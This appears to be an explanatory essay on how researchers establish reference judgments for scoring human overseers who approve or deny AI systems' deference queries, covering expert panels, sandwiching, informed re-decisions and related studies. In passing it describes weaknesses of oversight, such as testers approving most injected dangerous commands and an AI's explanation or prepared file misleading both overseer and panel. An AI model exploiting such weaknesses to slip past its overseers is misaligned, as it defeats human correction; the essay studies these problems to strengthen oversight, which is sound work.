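# How to establish what an overseer would decide with full information

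## What the reference judgment is and why it is needed

A reference judgment is the decision that researchers treat as correct when they score a decision someone actually made. Research on human oversight of AI depends on reference judgments to score the decisions of overseers, the people whose approval or decision an AI system seeks before it acts. When a system hands a choice to an overseer instead of acting on its own judgment, it makes a deference query. It normally includes an explanation, because the overseer may know far less about the situation than the system does. To find out whether the explanation worked, researchers have to compare the overseer's decision with the one the same overseer would have made knowing everything relevant. They cannot observe that fully informed decision, so they build a stand-in for it, and different ways of building one can give opposite answers.

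### Agents that ask before acting

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical version of this arrangement, in which an idealised reinforcement learner (a program that learns to collect reward) can turn to a "mentor", either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent keeps candidate models of how the world works and gives more weight to those that have predicted events well. It then considers only the most heavily weighted models, as many as it takes to cover a fraction β of its total belief, and picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward among them. At β = 0.95, it ignores the least plausible models, which together hold roughly 5% of its belief.

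An agent this pessimistic will not explore much, so it sometimes defers to the mentor, who then chooses the action. At every step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were right. The agent defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

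Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, that its queries become vanishingly rare, and that for a very wide class of events, a β close enough to 1 makes it very likely that the agent never causes one that has not happened before. The mentor could still cause such an event, so the theorem protects against a catastrophe only if people can trust the mentor not to cause it. A poor mentor also lowers the level of performance that the theorem guarantees. The mathematics does not include any explanation of the situation to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter do remark that in related schemes, where a mentor watches and steps in, the mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to critical failure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) keeps the mentor and has the agent ask for help in situations unlike anything in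 its experience, where some errors are beyond repair. Those situations may well be unfamiliar to the human too, in which case the value of the help depends heavily on how well the system describes them.

Programmers already answer deference queries all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Little follows from that figure alone, since most of the commands are presumably harmless and deserve approval. To learn more, Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session. Testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, and the rate slid from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The result is interpretable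 because the experimenters knew the right answer to that one prompt. (The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the number while arguing for an automatic check in place of prompts, so the exact percentage may not travel far.)

Asking overseers how confident they are cannot replace a reference judgment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

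### The agreement score and the gain

The agreement score is the share of cases in which the overseer's decision matches the reference judgment. For n queries, with d_i the overseer's decision on query i and r_i the reference judgment,

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i = r_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Researchers measure A once for overseers who receive the explanation and once for overseers who do not. The gain is the difference:

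$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}.$$

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the behavioral value of an explanation as the difference in a person's expected score with and without it. This value equals G when every match earns 1 and every mismatch 0, but it is more general because the score can also weigh some errors more heavily than others. This matters because the plain agreement score counts a wrong choice in a near-tie the same as a disastrous one.

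*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) applies the score in a user study. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied twelve actions proposed by an agent, six harmless and six that violated the user's stated instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an external auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows. Volunteers decided correctly 68.3% of the time when they saw a bare prompt, 73.3% when they saw the exact details of the pending action, 77.5% when they saw the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and 80.8% when they saw the same facts arranged to show the consequence of approving.

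The score rose 12.5 points from the bare prompt to the best display, and about three quarters of that gain came from adding facts. The last 3.3 points came from arranging the facts, and that gain is less certain. The study's adjusted estimate for that step was a 7.9-point fall in approvals of harmful actions, with an interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. The single score also hides a drop in correct approvals. Between the bare prompt and the best display, approvals of harmful actions fell from 55.0% to 24.2%, but approvals of harmless ones also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half the cases were harmful, so a volunteer who denied every action would have scored 50%.

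Gains can be zero or negative. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether beer reviews were positive, one style of explanation lowered accuracy by two points. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that mattered to the AI's prediction raised accuracy by ten points, and highlighting words at random raised it by seven. A positive gain therefore doesn't show that anyone understood the explanation. The wider record is not encouraging either: Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement. (It covers 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) correctly reports; Guo and colleagues count the effect sizes as studies.)

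Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal reasoner who sees the same data and draws every inference from it. An explanation computed from that data adds nothing for the ideal reasoner, so it can help people only because they miss things. If overseers already decide nearly as well as the ideal reasoner, a one-point gain may be the most an explanation could achieve.

### Testing a method where the answer is known

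Deference queries that matter often have no answer key, unlike the hotel reviews, where someone knew which were fake. The difficulty starts with defining what "correct" means for a human overseer.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, observe that people asked directly what an AI should do will often answer badly, because they have biases, lack knowledge, or face questions that need more thought than a person can give them. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may take knowledge of both medicine and law. Irving and Askell still think a right answer exists. They imagine pointing out the person's biases, providing all the knowledge in the world, and allowing unlimited time to think. Alignment, on their definition, could then mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Philosophers of informed choice have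 disputed whether such a procedure yields one answer, and Irving and Askell share some of this doubt.

They propose getting closer to that answer through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. They want to use debate for questions with no other source of truth, since they would train directly on such a source if they had one. But without one, nobody can measure whether the debate produced the right answer. They therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and they list criteria for choosing them. The evidence then comes from a different kind of question than the ones debate is meant for. Seven years later, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still finds it unclear whether debate and related proposals work on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

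Explanations in deference queries have a milder form of this problem. Even when reference judgments take far too much work to obtain for every query, it may be feasible to obtain them for a hundred, which is enough for a test. Irving and Askell address a similar question when they ask how to tell good judges from bad. They suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time to think, or known experts, but add that an experimenter still needs a source of truth to learn whether any of these comparisons works.

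### Full information and the known outcome

"Knowing everything relevant" can mean having full information or knowing the outcome. Full information means that the person deciding has and understands all the evidence available at the time. The known outcome is the true state of affairs, including how things turn out, which an experimenter may know but the person deciding could not. Irving and Askell expect some uncertainty about the future to remain after any amount of reflection, so their idealised thinker has full information but does not know the outcome.

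Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, hold that information arriving only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. They also showed that people find it hard to judge decisions that way. In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the odds were the same in both versions. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. That is probably an underestimate, since each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier rating. In the experiments where Baron and Hershey asked about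 it, people agreed that outcomes should not count. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 people online, and FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the replication as successful.

Outcomes provide some evidence about whether a decision was right. If the evaluator can't see what the decider knew, a bad result is a reasonable hint of a bad decision, and a long run of similar cases reveals the true odds. But a single outcome can't settle whether a decision was right given the evidence the evaluator already has.

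Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that experiments should score people against the best choice given the information they had. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast shouldn't lose points if the day stays dry. The best choice also depends on how bad it is to get wet, so experimenters must tell participants how they will score each result. They found that of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision.

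### The pump

In a hypothetical case, an AI system at a waterworks asks the manager whether to close a pump now or wait. Closing it guarantees a loss of 10. Waiting causes no loss unless the pump fails, and given all the evidence, the chance of failure is 0.3. The manager counts a failure as a loss of 30, while the engineers count it as 50.

| Basis of the reference judgment | Loss from closing | Loss from waiting | Correct decision |
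|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with full information | 10 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | Close |
| Manager with full information | 10 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | Wait |
| Known outcome: the pump fails | 10 | 30 or 50 | Close |
| Known outcome: the pump holds | 10 | 0 | Wait |

The manager and the engineers agree on every fact and have made no arithmetic mistakes, but they disagree about how bad a failure would be. The known outcome also depends on luck. Over a hundred such pumps, waiting is the better choice for the manager (an expected loss of 900 against 1,000), yet about thirty of those decisions would be marked wrong in an answer key built from outcomes.

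Now suppose that the manager, going by a warning light, first puts the chance of failure at 0.4. Waiting then has an expected loss of 12, so the manager would close the pump. The AI's explanation leads the manager to correct the estimate to 0.3 and wait. The effect of this same change on the agreement score depends on the reference. The score rises from 0 to 100% if the reference is the manager's own fully informed decision, but falls from 100% to 0 if it is the engineers' decision. If the reference is the outcome, the score rises from about 30% to about 70% over many such pumps.

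Researchers have three main ways of constructing the reference. An expert panel combines the judgments of several specialists, as in sandwiching, where experts check what non-experts achieved with an AI's help. At the waterworks, the panel would probably give the engineers' answer unless someone told it to use the manager's losses. In an informed re-decision, the manager decides again after ample time with all the materials, and researchers treat that answer as correct. In a hidden-fact task, the experimenters choose the decisive facts and withhold them from the person judging. They might hide an inspection record of a cracked shaft that makes failure all but certain. The manager and the engineers would both close the pump if they knew about the crack.

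## Panels of domain experts as the reference

The strongest argument for expert panels is that they can give an answer even when the overseer could never absorb the relevant information. Some overseers can't, however long they study it, so nobody can observe what they would have decided with a full understanding. The manager of the waterworks could spend a month with the pump's vibration records and still not know how to read them, while three pump engineers could probably settle the matter in an afternoon. The engineers can catch one another's mistakes, and researchers can put the same case to a second panel to see whether the answer holds. But the panel's answer can stand in for the manager's only if the engineers weigh a failure as the manager does, and experts often have their own priorities.

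### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed studying the supervision of AI by scoring non-experts against experts. The essay starts from GPT-3, then a leading language model, which seemed to have absorbed enough medical text to give better advice than strangers on Reddit but did not reliably do so. People who know less medicine than the model would need a way to get its best advice and to tell whether they had succeeded. To study this problem, Cotra suggested "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who can't program would try to train a coding model as well as expert engineers could, or people who barely know French would try to train a translator.

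*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental design for testing whether non-experts can get a model to do a task well, with domain experts as the judges. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that the model is doing the task well. The experts evaluate the result only after that, so their verdict also tests whether the non-experts' confidence was justified. The researchers then revise the oversight method and repeat the cycle, hoping to reach one that works the first time and no longer needs experts to check it.

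This design can test explanations with little change. The overseers take the place of the non-experts, the AI's explanation is the help they receive, and the experts' decision is the reference judgment. The design can't measure whether overseers judge better than the experts, because Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as the best supervision available. If an overseer with a good explanation got a case right that the experts got wrong, the overseer's answer would be scored as an error.

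The first experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys instead of an expert panel. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialised knowledge, and others from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story. With a chatbot's help, they beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These figures leave out one of the five participants on each task, who had scored far higher unaided than the rest (84% against 57% on MMLU) and so hardly counted as a non-expert. The exclusion is reasonable, but with only five participants, the results depend visibly on who counts as a non-expert. The experiment also still relied indirectly on the experts who wrote the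 exams, and any mistakes they made carry over into the results.

### Choosing the experts

Most of the practical experience with panels comes from medicine. Many diseases have no single error-free test, so to measure the accuracy of a new test, researchers ask several clinicians to diagnose each patient from the rest of the file. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 such studies. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed another 318, published between June 2012 and October 2022. Of these later studies, 31% tested software, such as an AI model. The same procedure can be applied to deference queries, with the query in place of the patient and the overseer's decision after reading the explanation in place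 of the new test.

The median panel in the 318 studies had three members. Panels were about as small in the earlier review, and Bertens and colleagues thought this was low, since researchers convene panels for hard cases. They recommend an odd number of members when the panel votes, the same members for every case if possible, and someone from every relevant field.

Whoever picks the experts can influence the answer. Engineers who design pumps may see danger in a vibration that operators used to old machines regard as normal. Many of the studies that Bertens and colleagues read did not give the profession or experience of the panel members they called "experts". Researchers can publish their selection criteria so that readers can judge the choice, and they can screen candidates on cases with known answers. But success on those cases is only indirect evidence about unsolved ones, and there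 may be no specialists to recruit for the unfamiliar situations where an AI system most needs help.

Adding members helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, if each expert is right with probability p and errs independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

which is 0.896 when p = 0.8. A majority of five reaches 0.942. Now suppose that the experts all learned from the same textbook, and that in a tenth of cases the textbook misleads all of them. In the other cases each is right eight times in nine, independently. Each expert is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three is now right with probability 0.869, and no panel of any size can exceed 0.9. Two of these experts would also agree with each other in 82% of cases, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. High agreement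 can therefore accompany a worse panel.

The usual remedy for shared training is to mix specialties or schools of thought. Only 23% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed had mixed panels, while 63% drew all members from the same field. Mixing doesn't correct errors that all the fields share. It may also leave each part of the case to the one member who understands it, so that each part gets only one expert's judgment.

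### What the panel sees

In 79 of the 81 studies in the 2013 review, panel members worked from written summaries, and only nine studies also supplied original material such as X-ray images. The person who writes the summary decides what the panel can notice. This is a serious weakness for deference queries, because the AI system often holds most of the information. If the system prepares both the panel's file and the overseer's explanation, the panel and the overseer will both miss any fact it left out, and may agree on the wrong decision. Researchers can have someone else compile the file from the original records, but that won't reveal records that the system never collected, and complete logs may be too long for anyone to read.

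The file should also stop at the moment of the decision. Of the studies that reported what the panel saw, 27% included information from later follow-up. This makes sense for a diagnosis, because a tumour that is obvious six months later was probably there at the start. For a decision, it invites hindsight bias, which Baron and Hershey found in people's ratings of a surgeon's choice. *Symptom checkers* (2026), on apps that advise people whether to seek care, suggests that panels could review patients after some time and decide in retrospect which action would have been appropriate. Such a panel could easily fault an app for advising rest to someone whose indigestion turned out to be a heart attack, even if nothing at the time suggested one. Withholding the outcome removes the most direct cause of hindsight bias, but experts may still recognise a well-known case, or suspect that something went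 wrong because researchers are asking about it. Mixing in routine cases that ended well would give experts less reason to suspect this.

The panel should not see the AI's recommendation before it decides. In medical research, panel members who know the result of the test under study can give it too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. This is called incorporation bias. Similarly, an AI's explanation could persuade both the overseer and the panel of something false, which would raise the agreement score. Even so, the panel saw the result of the test under study in 18% of the 318 studies. Most of these studies compared a new test with the one it might replace.

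Withholding everything related to the test is often impractical. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the passage between the ear and the throat, six specialists formed two panels of three. They judged each patient from a standard slide with the history, examination and hearing results. The researchers withheld the results of the tests under study, except for one that ear clinics routinely use. They also gave 20 patients to both panels to see whether the panels agreed. This check takes little work, but only 21% of the studies in the 2013 review gave any figure for the reproducibility of their panels' judgments.

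Blinding can withhold real evidence from the panel. An AI system may have spotted a pattern in the pump's vibrations that the engineers missed, and a panel that isn't told about it lacks full information. One remedy is staged unblinding, in which the panel decides first without the AI's recommendation and then again with it. Two of the 81 studies did something like this. Researchers then know how many verdicts the recommendation changed, but not whether the panel learned something or just deferred to the AI.

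The expert who settles disagreements also needs to judge without seeing the answer key. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models choose what a given character would choose. Four experts who had not helped to build it audited it. Three of them answered 176 questions with the key hidden. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. The fourth expert then compared the keyed answer with the alternatives on those 19 and approved it every time. The key is probably sound, since a majority chose each keyed answer without seeing the key, but the fourth expert's approval adds little evidence.

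### From separate votes to one verdict

Kellerhuis and colleagues distinguish four ways in which panels reached a verdict.

| Type of panel | What the members do | Share of 318 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Judge alone; a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines their answers | 33% |
| Consensus | Discuss every case and try to agree | 27% |
| Staged | Judge alone, then discuss the cases on which they differ | 11% |
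| Tiebreaker | Judge alone; another expert decides where they differ | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | | 21% |

Discussion lets one member point out what the others overlooked, but it can also lead the others to defer to a senior or forceful member. A unanimous verdict looks the same on record in both cases. If members write down their own answers before the discussion, as in a staged panel, researchers can see who changed their answer and in which direction, though they still have to work out why.

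In the Delphi method, panel members don't meet. A coordinator collects their anonymous answers and reasons, sends everyone a summary, and asks them to answer again, usually over several rounds. Members can't tell which arguments came from senior colleagues, but they can see what the majority thinks. Some will move towards the majority because they are unsure or tired, so agreement reached in later rounds is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement in the first round.

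Some independent panels discard every case without a unanimous verdict. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this, because the remaining cases are the easy ones and make the test look better than it is. In a study of deference queries, this practice would remove many of the queries that most needed an overseer.

A better approach is to keep the disagreement and have each expert state how sure they are. Researchers did this in only 5% of the 318 studies. A simulation published in 2019 found that forcing experts into a yes-or-no verdict can bias estimates of accuracy. An expert who is 55% sure that closing the pump is right casts the same vote as one who is 99% sure, but an overseer who disagrees with the first has hardly made a mistake. However, experts can be wrong even when they say they are sure.

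Poor reporting makes all of this hard for outsiders to assess. In the 2013 review, 83% of studies omitted at least one important detail of how the panel worked, and reporting had not improved over the years.

### How often experts agree in AI evaluations

Several prominent evaluations of AI systems now rely on expert judgment, and how often the experts agree gives some idea of how consistent a panel's verdicts would be. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes one of these evaluations, HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good reply. To check the automated grading, physicians also marked whether replies met some of these criteria.

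Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks, covering 29,511 cases. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two judges, so a split usually left no majority. Agreement in the other 77.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at that rate at random would agree on about 65% of cases. (Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians from HealthBench's original analysis, which presumably used a different calculation.)

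Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from particular cases, or from physicians who might have marked the same case differently on another day. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording as in cases without uncertainty. Real medical ambiguity made no difference. Researchers can supply missing context when they build a panel, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreements would probably remain.

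GDPval, also from OpenAI, compares the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, recruited experts with at least four years of experience, and put them through an interview, a background check and a quiz. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled pieces of work and said which was better. If H₁ and H₂ are two experts' verdicts on the same comparison, with 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, then their agreement is

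$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|.$$

The average agreement between experts was 70.8%. One expert's tie and another's clear preference count as half an agreement, so the experts gave identical verdicts less often than that. In a separate check, new experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Rewriting everything in a neutral style would hide these clues, but it would also change the work being compared.

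Code review is closer to a deference query, because the expert has to approve or refuse a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Introducing FrontierCode* whether the maintainers of an open-source project, the people who decide what goes into it, would accept an AI's code. More than 20 maintainers turned their standards into written criteria, some of which a change must meet to pass. One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through that function and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text, but the solution fails because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. An overseer who doesn't program would struggle to see this problem even if shown every fact.

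To test the criteria, the maintainer who wrote each task also tried to pass it with deliberately bad code, and wrote a valid alternative solution to check that the criteria accepted it. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, against 54.6% on the previous version, and SWE-2 fell from third to last among the six models listed. Both the tasks and the criteria changed, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the stricter criteria. Neither announcement reports how often maintainers agree about the same change.

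METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) offers a rough substitute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without telling them which were which. The projects had accepted all 47 human changes years earlier, but the maintainers accepted 68% of them. Many of the rejected ones were nearly good enough, and the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, so 68% probably understates how consistent they are in ordinary work. METR divides the AI models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this inconsistency. The correction is fair if maintainers sometimes reject good code but rarely accept bad code, which the 47 human changes cannot establish.

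### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Agreement rates don't show when the experts are all wrong together, or when one expert wrote the answer and nobody checked it properly. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions across many academic subjects, has had this problem. After outside reviewers reported ambiguous questions and wrong answers, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the whole exam. Outside specialists checked each question and its answer, AI models attempted it up to eight times, and internal experts decided whether to accept it as written. When a question looked repairable, two teams of specialists separately proposed corrections and another expert settled the final version.

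Only 668 questions, or 27%, passed unchanged, and another 1,143 needed revision. Some of these were badly posed rather than wrongly answered, so the share with plainly wrong answers is presumably lower. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam. They scored 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original question or answer was faulty, because they had been losing marks for disagreeing with mistakes.

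Some of that improvement may come from how Zhai and colleagues made the repairs. AI models helped to flag suspicious questions and sometimes proposed corrections, and experts who see a model's answer may lean towards it. The experts had the final say, though, and a model's persistent disagreement with an answer key is a sensible reason to recheck it. A cleaner check would have had separate specialists solve a sample of the revised questions without seeing the models' answers. The other 689 questions, 28% of the exam, are still unresolved, some because specialists disagreed and others because the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle them.

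## The overseer's own decision after unlimited time with all the materials

An informed re-decision uses the overseer's own second answer after full study, which keeps the experts' priorities out of the reference. No other method puts the overseer's own values and responsibilities into it directly. The waterworks manager may count a failed pump as a loss of only 30 because a reservoir would cover the first few hours, and may want to avoid an unplanned shutdown after promising the hospital a steady supply. Much of this isn't written down, and the manager might struggle to put a number on it, but can still take it into account when deciding, while a panel would have to guess. The manager also has to answer for the decision afterwards, and has duties to staff and customers that outside engineers don't share. If the manager studies every record and still stands by a hurried decision, an expert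 who calls it wrong is probably disagreeing about what matters. The exception is when the manager has misunderstood the records, and that possibility causes most of the method's problems.

### Two measures of a correct vote

Political scientists have tried this method on voters. In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) call a vote "correct" if the voter would have cast the same one with full information about the candidates. This is very close to the definition of a reference judgment, with the voter as the overseer.

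To test it, they ran mock presidential elections, which *Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice* (Redlawsk and Lau, 2005) describes in detail. The six candidates were invented politicians, two in one party and four in the other. Each participant registered with a party and had about 20 minutes to choose one of its candidates. Headings scrolled down a computer screen, and participants clicked on those they wanted to read. A heading that scrolled away might never return, and political advertisements took over the screen at regular intervals. There were 344 items in all, far more than anyone could take in: 45 about each candidate, plus 74 endorsements and poll results.

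After the primary, participants in some of the elections reconsidered their vote using briefing books on two candidates, the one they had voted for and one other, according to Rutgers University's profile *Richard Lau*. In four-candidate primaries, the computer picked a rival whose views were close to those of the participant's choice. The researchers encouraged people to change their minds without embarrassment if the new information warranted it. About 70% said they would vote the same way. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) puts the share at about two thirds.

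It is hard to say whether that share is too high or too low. Some people who switched between two similar candidates had probably made no real mistake, so the figure may understate how well people voted. But it may overstate it if some people kept their vote out of loyalty. And in a four-candidate race, someone who preferred their choice to the one rival in the briefing book might still have preferred a third candidate to both.

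Lau and Redlawsk also built a second measure, which never asks the voter to decide again. Experts place the candidates on the issues, and a questionnaire records the voter's own preferences. The researchers infer the voter's priorities from what the voter looked at during the campaign. In the experiments, a topic counted as important if the voter had looked it up for at least two candidates, on the assumption that a single look might be idle curiosity. If K is the set of important topics and f_ck says how well candidate c suits the voter on topic k, from −1 to +1, the candidate's score is

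$$S_c = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} f_{ck},$$

and the correct vote goes to the candidate with the highest score. For the manager's pump, the equivalent would be to take the 0.3 chance of failure from the engineers and the loss of 30 from the manager.

Lau and colleagues report that the two measures correlated at about 0.61 and agreed in over 74% of cases, which they regard as good initial support for the second measure. The support is modest, because two unrelated measures that each marked 70% of votes correct would still agree 58% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show which measure is right when they disagree, which happens in up to a quarter of cases. The voter may have misread the briefing book, or the formula may have missed something the voter cared about, such as a dislike of one candidate that no questionnaire item captured.

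*Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2012), a book chapter with the same title as the article, describes the voter's own verdict as the easier measure to defend on principle. But the chapter relies mainly on the formula, because the researchers had voters' verdicts from only two of their studies, and only on two candidates each. The formula also works with ordinary election surveys, and the researchers used it to estimate that about 75% of votes were correct across the five American presidential elections from 1972 to 1988.

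### Light bulbs and energy costs

Economists have used a similar design with real purchases. Allcott and Taubinsky's *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015) tested whether Americans avoided energy-saving light bulbs because they disliked them or because they didn't know how much money they would save. Each of the 1,533 participants in the online experiment had $10 to spend on either one compact fluorescent bulb or a pack of four ordinary incandescent ones. Most participants made 15 choices at different prices, saw two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. One choice was drawn at random and carried out, and participants received the bulbs by post.

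The main information screen showed that eight years of light cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, including electricity. Participants could read and hear the text, and then had to type in the difference. Only 64% typed $40 on the first attempt. By the end 89% had, some after the screen had told them the answer. A control group saw screens about unrelated topics, such as trends in light bulb sales.

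The information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30 on average. When both packages cost the same, about 77% of informed participants chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The other 23% still preferred incandescents after learning about the $40. A panel of energy experts concerned only with cost would have judged all of those choices wrong. An informed re-decision counts them as correct. That seems right if these participants dislike the fluorescent bulb's light or the wait while it warms up, but some of them may not have taken in the figures.

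To treat the second choice as the correct one, Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the screens informed everyone fully, drew their full attention to energy costs, and did nothing else. They call this perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Treating any informed re-decision as correct requires the same assumption. One check was encouraging. Participants who saw the fluorescent bulb's drawbacks as well as its savings made choices that did not differ detectably from those of participants who saw only the savings. If people had merely been trying to please the researchers, the balanced version should have weakened the effect.

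But in a second experiment, in a home improvement chain's shops, information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought, and the researchers could rule out an increase of much more than 5 percentage points. Shoppers in the control group may have learned some of the facts from displays, or the busy setting may have weakened the message. Either way, what people choose "with the information" depends on how and where they receive it.

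### A weekend of deliberation

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, brings them together to study and discuss the issues, and then surveys them again. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe one called America in One Room, which gathered 526 registered voters in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants considered 47 policy proposals, with briefing materials that experts and an advisory committee with opposing views had vetted for balance. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts. Before and after the event, they rated each proposal from 0 to 10 in a confidential questionnaire. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

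Some changes were very large. Support among Republicans for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while opposition among Democrats rose from 58% to 75%. Republican support for protecting people who came to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. The control group hardly changed. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left in the other four policy areas.

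This is much closer to ample time with all the materials than a two-minute screen is, but using it with overseers raises two difficulties. In earlier deliberative polls that separated information from discussion, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. So an overseer who is given documents and time to read them may keep much the same view without having weighed the evidence properly. Discussion could help, but it brings other people's priorities into a reference meant to exclude them. Confidential answers reduce the pressure to conform, but they can't stop one persuasive participant from swaying many others.

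The other difficulty is that the change may not last. Ten months later, participants' views had largely drifted back, and there was little or no lasting effect on their policy opinions compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues don't think this matters for consulting the public, because the useful judgment is the one people reach while the arguments are fresh. That is a sensible rule for overseers too, and it means recording the second decision promptly. The rule is harder to defend if the manager would reverse the decision a week later. Whether studying the materials changed the manager's knowledge or the manager's values is a separate problem.

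### Whether time and materials are enough

For some questions, time and materials clearly aren't enough. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields worked on them at length with open access to the web, and still scored far below specialists. The questions were written to be hard to answer by searching the web, so the result is little evidence of how common such questions are. But it does show that an intelligent person with a search engine and a free hour can still be far from full information.

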